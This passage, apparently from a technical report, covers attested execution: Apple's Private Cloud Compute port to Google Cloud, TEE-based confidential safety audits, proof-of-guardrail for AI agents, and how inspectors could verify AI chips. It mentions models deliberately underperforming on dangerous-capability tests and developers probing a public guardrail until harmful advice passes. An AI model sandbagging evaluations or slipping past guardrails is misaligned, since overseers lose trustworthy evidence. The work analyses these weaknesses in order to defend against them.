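| What the user's device checks | Server's certificate, and measurements against the public log | Apple's approval of the software; handling of Intel, Nvidia and Titan evidence not described |

In its June announcement, Apple says it restarts the shared inference software frequently, which limits how long data can stay in memory, but it doesn't describe a new way to make old disk contents unreadable. It also doesn't say whether the ban on run-time compilation still applies. The ban would be harder to keep on Nvidia GPUs because much of their software compiles kernels as it runs.

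Adding a second type of server can also weaken non-targetability. The load balancer can identify which model a phone needs and send the request only to servers that run that model. If 100 of the 1,000 servers in the earlier example run it, one compromised server among them can read 5% of that model's requests instead of 0.5%. Apple's announcement gives no fleet sizes, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure.

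### The added protections

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, discussed the port at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple considers confidential computing insufficient by itself. Krstić presented a scale for cloud AI services:

- Level 0 relies on company policy.
- Level 1 adds measured startup and tamper-resistant logs.
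- Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and non-targetability.
- Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reports Krstić's view that most production services reach level 1 at best. Apple wrote this scale, and its top level closely matches what Apple added on Google Cloud, so the scale is more useful as a list of defences than as a ranking of companies.

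The most unusual addition is that Apple counts the firmware and operating system of Google's host as trusted, even though the port uses TEEs, so they must meet the same rules on inspection and administrator access as Apple's own code. This protects against a host that spies on the virtual machine through leaks like those Gu and colleagues found on the H100. A host that runs only inspected software and gives administrators no way to log in should contain nothing that collects the leaked information.

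*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack that outsiders can inspect. The drawback is that there is much more code to check. A flaw in the host matters more under Apple's rules than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine, but only because Apple requires more of the host.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. Like Sakurai's machine certificates, the ledger could stop a thief who has a signing key from a second-hand Intel server. This works only if whoever checks the evidence also checks the ledger, and Apple has not explained who does that. The ledger can't show whether someone altered a listed machine. For its own servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each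 machine and checks the machine again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple's announcement does not describe a similar inspection of Google's machines.

The third addition is meant to protect against a failure at a single vendor, such as a stolen Intel key or a dishonest chipmaker. If a component could leak user data when compromised, its attestation must use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple's original system had only one root of trust, made by Apple itself.

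How much this helps depends on which vendors attest which components, and Apple has not published that. Suppose Intel and Titan both attest the same server. A thief with a stolen Intel key and a server at home could forge the Intel report, but would have no Titan chip from Google's fleet to produce the other. Someone inside a Google data centre could pair a forged Intel report with a genuine Titan one unless something binds the two. Because Google makes Titan and runs the data centre, the two roots of trust provide less independent protection against a Google insider than against an outside thief.

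Finally, on TDX, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. Apple's own chips have a security processor, the Secure Enclave, that prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt requests. TDX has no such processor, so if the keys were in the same virtual machine as the inference software, a bug in that software could expose them. With separate virtual machines, an attacker who takes over the inference software can read the requests it is handling but can't copy the keys for later use. A second virtual machine is still weaker than a separate security processor against physical attacks, because its keys may be in ordinary server memory.

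### What outsiders can check

Researchers can check much of Apple's version. Apple has published source code for attestation and for the checks on the user's device. SecurityWeek reported that Apple's tools let anyone inspect releases, check the log for consistency, start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac and run test requests. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a flaw that a researcher had found with these tools and for which Apple paid $150,000. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026), Apple fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone had exploited it. The Space Lab's lesson, which applies to any attested service, is that checking whether a server runs approved software can miss configuration data that changes how the software behaves.

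Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log, so a release could serve users for almost three months before anyone outside Apple can examine it.

For the Google Cloud version, Apple has promised to publish all the binaries, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bounty programme. That access matters more than it did for the original, because a Mac can run a close copy of an Apple server but not of an Intel server with Nvidia GPUs. Apple also promised an updated security guide later in 2026. In July, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a much longer contents list for the guide, but none of the chapter titles mentions Google Cloud, TDX or Nvidia. On 18 August, the June announcement was still the latest post about the service on Apple's security blog.

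The new list includes a chapter called "Transitive Trust", on servers that check other servers' attestation on behalf of the user's device, much as they do in Google's own Private AI Compute.

Outsiders still have to trust Apple on several important facts, including whether the hardware ledger is complete and which vendors are behind each component. Apple commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares servers for the service, but the audit covered only Apple's own servers, and the latest audit period ended in April 2026, before the Google Cloud launch.

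The protections were also incomplete at the start. In June, Apple said that the Google Cloud version would gradually gain the full set during the summer preview. It didn't list which ones were missing, so anyone who sent sensitive data then had no public way to tell which protections already applied. iOS 27 had shipped by September, but the end of the preview doesn't prove that every protection is on.

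Users get some information about where their data goes. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple added a notice for features that send data to Google Cloud. Users can also export a list of the requests their phone sent to Private Cloud Compute, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*. Neither the notice nor the list is signed evidence of which hardware handled a request. A developer asked Apple for such evidence in a June forum thread, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, which shows no reply.

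### A checklist for porting an attested service

Apple could spend far more on its port than most companies, and it controls both the phones and the server software. The order of work below should still suit a smaller service.

1. Write down each promise to users without naming a chip. If a promise makes sense only on the old hardware, decide now whether to drop it.
2. Next to each promise, list the mechanism that enforces it today. Include side effects that nobody thinks of as security features, such as a disk key that disappears at restart.
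3. Name a replacement for each mechanism that the new hardware lacks, and test it by attacking it.
4. List the new adversaries. A move to a rented data centre adds the operator's staff, and each new chip adds a maker who could sign false evidence.
5. Record every machine's identity before it goes into service, and make the verifier reject any machine that isn't on the list.
6. For each signing key, work out what a thief could do with that key alone. If the answer is "read user data", require evidence from a second vendor and bind both pieces to the same machine and session.
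7. Keep decryption keys away from the program that reads incoming requests.
8. Measure configuration files as well as programs, or make the programs reject any setting that the developers have not approved.
9. Update the client software before sending it to the new servers. Old clients should refuse evidence that they don't understand.
10. Check how many servers can handle each type of request, because a small group makes individual users easier to target.
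11. Give outside researchers a way to test the new version on the new hardware, since tools for the old chip may not run there.
12. Publish a dated list of the protections that aren't on yet, and keep sensitive requests on the old servers until they are.

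## Proving to outsiders what ran

The hospital and the software company in the earlier example can withhold their secrets from a machine that fails a check. An auditor, regulator or treaty inspector owns neither the chips nor the model, and usually has no secret to withhold. These outsiders want to know whether a model passed a safety test, whether a safeguard ran, or whether a company or country stayed within an agreed limit. Attested execution can help a good deal with the first two questions, but much less with the third.

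### Safety tests on a secret model

A developer may refuse to show its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may refuse to show the developer the test questions, because the developer could train the model on the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE that both sides can check.

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, a program in another TEE first compresses it and signs hashes of the full and compressed versions.
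2. The developer and the auditor check the test machine's evidence. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The test produces a single overall score. The TEE signs the score with hashes of the model, program and questions, and the signed record goes into a public log.
3. When the developer later offers the model to users, a program in a TEE compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the model, the prompt and the test score.

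Without the last step, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three tests. It used only CPUs and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, is for a CPU without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The small losses that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200 suggest it could be much lower.

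Compression matters more for what the result means. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the GPU version scored 58.9%, though the two also had different context sizes. The signature from the first step proves that one model was made from the other, but not that they behave alike. A regulator should therefore ask for the score of the version that users will get.

The parties can also repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers and decide later which signatures to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off as real, but a flaw in any one TEE could leak the weights and the questions.

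Governments have started to try this approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. A signed score is still only as informative as the test. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, the TEE will sign the misleading score.

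### Proof that a safeguard ran

An audit score doesn't show what happened during a particular conversation. Many developers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) add a guardrail that checks the agent's answers or actions, but users of an online agent normally have to take the developer's word that it is on.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, the developer places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, and the TEE measures both. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and all its inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement and the previously described hash of the input and response. A user can then confirm, without seeing the agent's code, that the public guardrail ran.

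The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They changed a line of the guardrail ten times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification failed every time, as it should. The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer with a TEE than without one. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took five milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

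The paper warns developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also download the open-source guardrail and test different wordings on it until one gets harmful advice through. The user would then receive that advice along with a valid proof.

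The software around the guardrail leaves two further gaps. The private agent might exploit a bug in the wrapper to skip the check, so the paper suggests limiting the agent to text prompts that cannot run as code. In the tests, the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside online service. The measurement covered the code that made the call, but users had to trust the service to run the real model.

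An auditor who needs to know what an agent did over a longer period could use a signed log. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents on AMD CPUs and Nvidia H100s in confidential mode. Omega records each action and the rule that allowed it in a log where any later change can be detected.

### Is the technology ready for regulators?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to oversee AI through its hardware. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D", or "speculative". Attesting AI workloads with TEEs is rated "requires R&D" when the evidence has to satisfy a regulator or treaty body. Physical inspection is the only one of the six verification methods rated "currently deployable".

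One of Ansari's main reasons is out of date. Citing an older source, the paper states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues say something similar. The eight-GPU modes on Hopper and Blackwell and Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack, all described earlier, make both statements outdated.

Ansari's "requires R&D" rating, defined as plausible but without a working prototype, is still reasonable for the largest training runs, which use thousands of accelerators. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues tested one small model on CPUs. A run on 7,200 Rubin GPUs would need 100 racks, and an inspector would have to combine the evidence from all of them and check that they worked on the same job.

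The threat is also different from the one a cloud customer faces. A treaty inspector may trust neither the chip's maker nor the data centre's operator, and the government under inspection may own the building and the chips, which would let it carry out the physical attacks described earlier. Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about today's chips, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology in 2024.

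### Why attestation cannot prove absence

Many rules forbid an activity, such as training a model above a certain size without a licence. To show that nobody broke such a rule, an inspector needs claim 7 from the earlier list, that nothing relevant ran elsewhere. A single signature can't establish this because it describes one device at one time. A missing signature could mean that a chip is old, broken, switched off or busy with forbidden work. The inspector will notice a missing signature only if the chip is on a list, which has to come from a source other than attestation.

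In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector first checks that the declared uses of large computing clusters are accurate and follow the rules, and then checks that there are no undeclared uses. Signed records from the chips could cover the first check. They could also reveal undeclared work on known chips, if the firmware made it impossible to skip a record. They would not reveal a cluster that the inspector doesn't know about.

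Even a special-purpose design has this gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to supervise its work. This design would still need a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, because someone could make chips without the extra processor or stockpile older ones.

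Splitting a large job can also hide it. Ansari repeats a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. A developer could divide that training into 58 jobs of 10²² operations and rent computing for them from different cloud companies. Each company could supply genuine evidence about a job too small to report. If the jobs ran on chips from different makers, the evidence would also go to different verifiers, and someone would have to combine it.

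Splitting a training run is becoming easier. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one run the machines exchanged results only every 38 minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives distributed training as one reason to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

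Nuclear inspectors learned that good results from declared sites can be misleading. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to use much wider information about each country.

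### Ten thousand accelerators

Suppose the owner of a data centre tells an inspector that it has 10,000 accelerators. Of these, 7,000 can attest, and all 7,000 pass.

An ordinary fleet can produce this result. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but offers attestation only for the last two. A company with 7,000 Blackwell GPUs and 3,000 Hopper GPUs would see 7,000 passes and no attestation results for the other 3,000. Hopper GPUs can attest in confidential mode, but this service doesn't check them.

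The passes show that 7,000 genuine chips had approved firmware and settings at the service's last check, which runs daily or on demand, but not what those chips were computing. To learn that, the inspector would need evidence from the virtual machines about the programs they loaded, collected throughout the period the rule covers.

If an owner declares 10,000 accelerators and 7,000 of them attest, attestation gives the inspector no information about the other 3,000. They may be idle, in another country or all training a forbidden model, or they may not exist. The inspector has only the owner's word for their type, location, firmware and use, and for the total of 10,000. If the owner had 12,000 accelerators, the attestation results would be the same.

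A report that "100% of attesting chips passed" would be true but very misleading, because it would leave out the 3,000 unchecked chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so those chips alone could be enough for a serious violation. If they were replaced with newer chips, the inspector would still need to know where the old ones went.

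Outside evidence can narrow the gap.

| Evidence | What it could show about the 3,000 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | How many chips the owner bought, and their serial numbers | Forged papers and private resales |
| Inspection of the site | That the chips are there and working | What they do after the inspectors leave |
| Power meters | Whether the site uses more electricity than its declared work needs | Which kind of computing used the power |
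| Devices that sample network traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Jobs whose chips seldom communicate |
| Response times | That a chip is near a known place | Chips that do not answer |

Sampling reduces the work of an inspection. If 30 of the 3,000 chips are missing and the inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should cause little disruption.

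But serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, where possible, having a running chip sign a challenge. A dummy server would fail, but the 3,000 chips in the example cannot be tested this way.

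Power and network checks are less developed. Climate simulations can draw high power for long periods, as AI training does, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest training. Baker and colleagues propose network devices that both sides would examine before installation, but engineers still have to develop suitable devices and a reliable way to compare the traffic with the declared work.

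### What a fast reply proves about location

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server at a known place sends a chip a challenge and gets the reply *t* milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. For example, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

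A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that a chip is near an approved place. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far from a forbidden place, because the owner can delay it. The chip should sign its reply with its own key, or the owner could have another chip answer for it. Someone who takes over one of the known servers could still falsify the reply times. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

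Nvidia is developing this kind of check, reportedly for Blackwell first. On 30 November 2026, it announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

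Older chips might use a weaker method that needs no key from the maker. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern serves as a fingerprint, which stayed almost constant on one GPU through six hours of heavy use. They combined the fingerprint with response times from a public measurement network. For a rented B200, 169 probes responded, one with a physically impossible time. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its stated location and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

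This could help with the 3,000 chips, but only if the owner agrees to run the test, and the test doesn't check firmware. The fingerprints also distinguished two different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The 3,000 chips are identical, so an inspector would need to tell apart chips of the same model. That is harder, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier studies for it.

If the owner cooperates with all these checks, the inspector might conclude that about 3,000 working chips of the stated type were in the building on the day of the visit, and that the site's electricity use since then roughly fits the declared work. This is much stronger evidence than the owner's word, but weaker than a signed record of what each chip loaded.

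### Secrecy helps and hinders inspection

Companies and governments are more likely to accept inspection if it doesn't expose their models. With a TEE, an inspector can run a test and receive only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues also describe a way to run such tests without trusting the developer's chips. The inspector supplies and guards a small computing cluster, while the developer controls the room around it and limits what information can leave.

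Confidential computing can protect a hospital's patient records, but it can also help a developer hide a forbidden training run. Regulators have looked to cloud companies to report suspicious jobs, and confidential computing is meant to stop those companies from seeing inside the jobs they host. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the accelerators' cores were. Nvidia's confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, which could remove some of those signs.

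A regulator could require customers who run large jobs in confidential mode to send evidence about the program to an approved verifier. The cloud company still couldn't see the data, and the regulator would learn which program had loaded. Critics raise the serious objection that a central record of who owns and uses AI chips could leak commercial secrets or help an oppressive government. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large computing jobs and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

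Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from an attested audit. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor shows the test program and questions only to the regulator. Anyone can check that a model received its published score, but outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were good. Auditors could publish questions once they stop using them, which would let other researchers assess the test without helping developers prepare for the next one.
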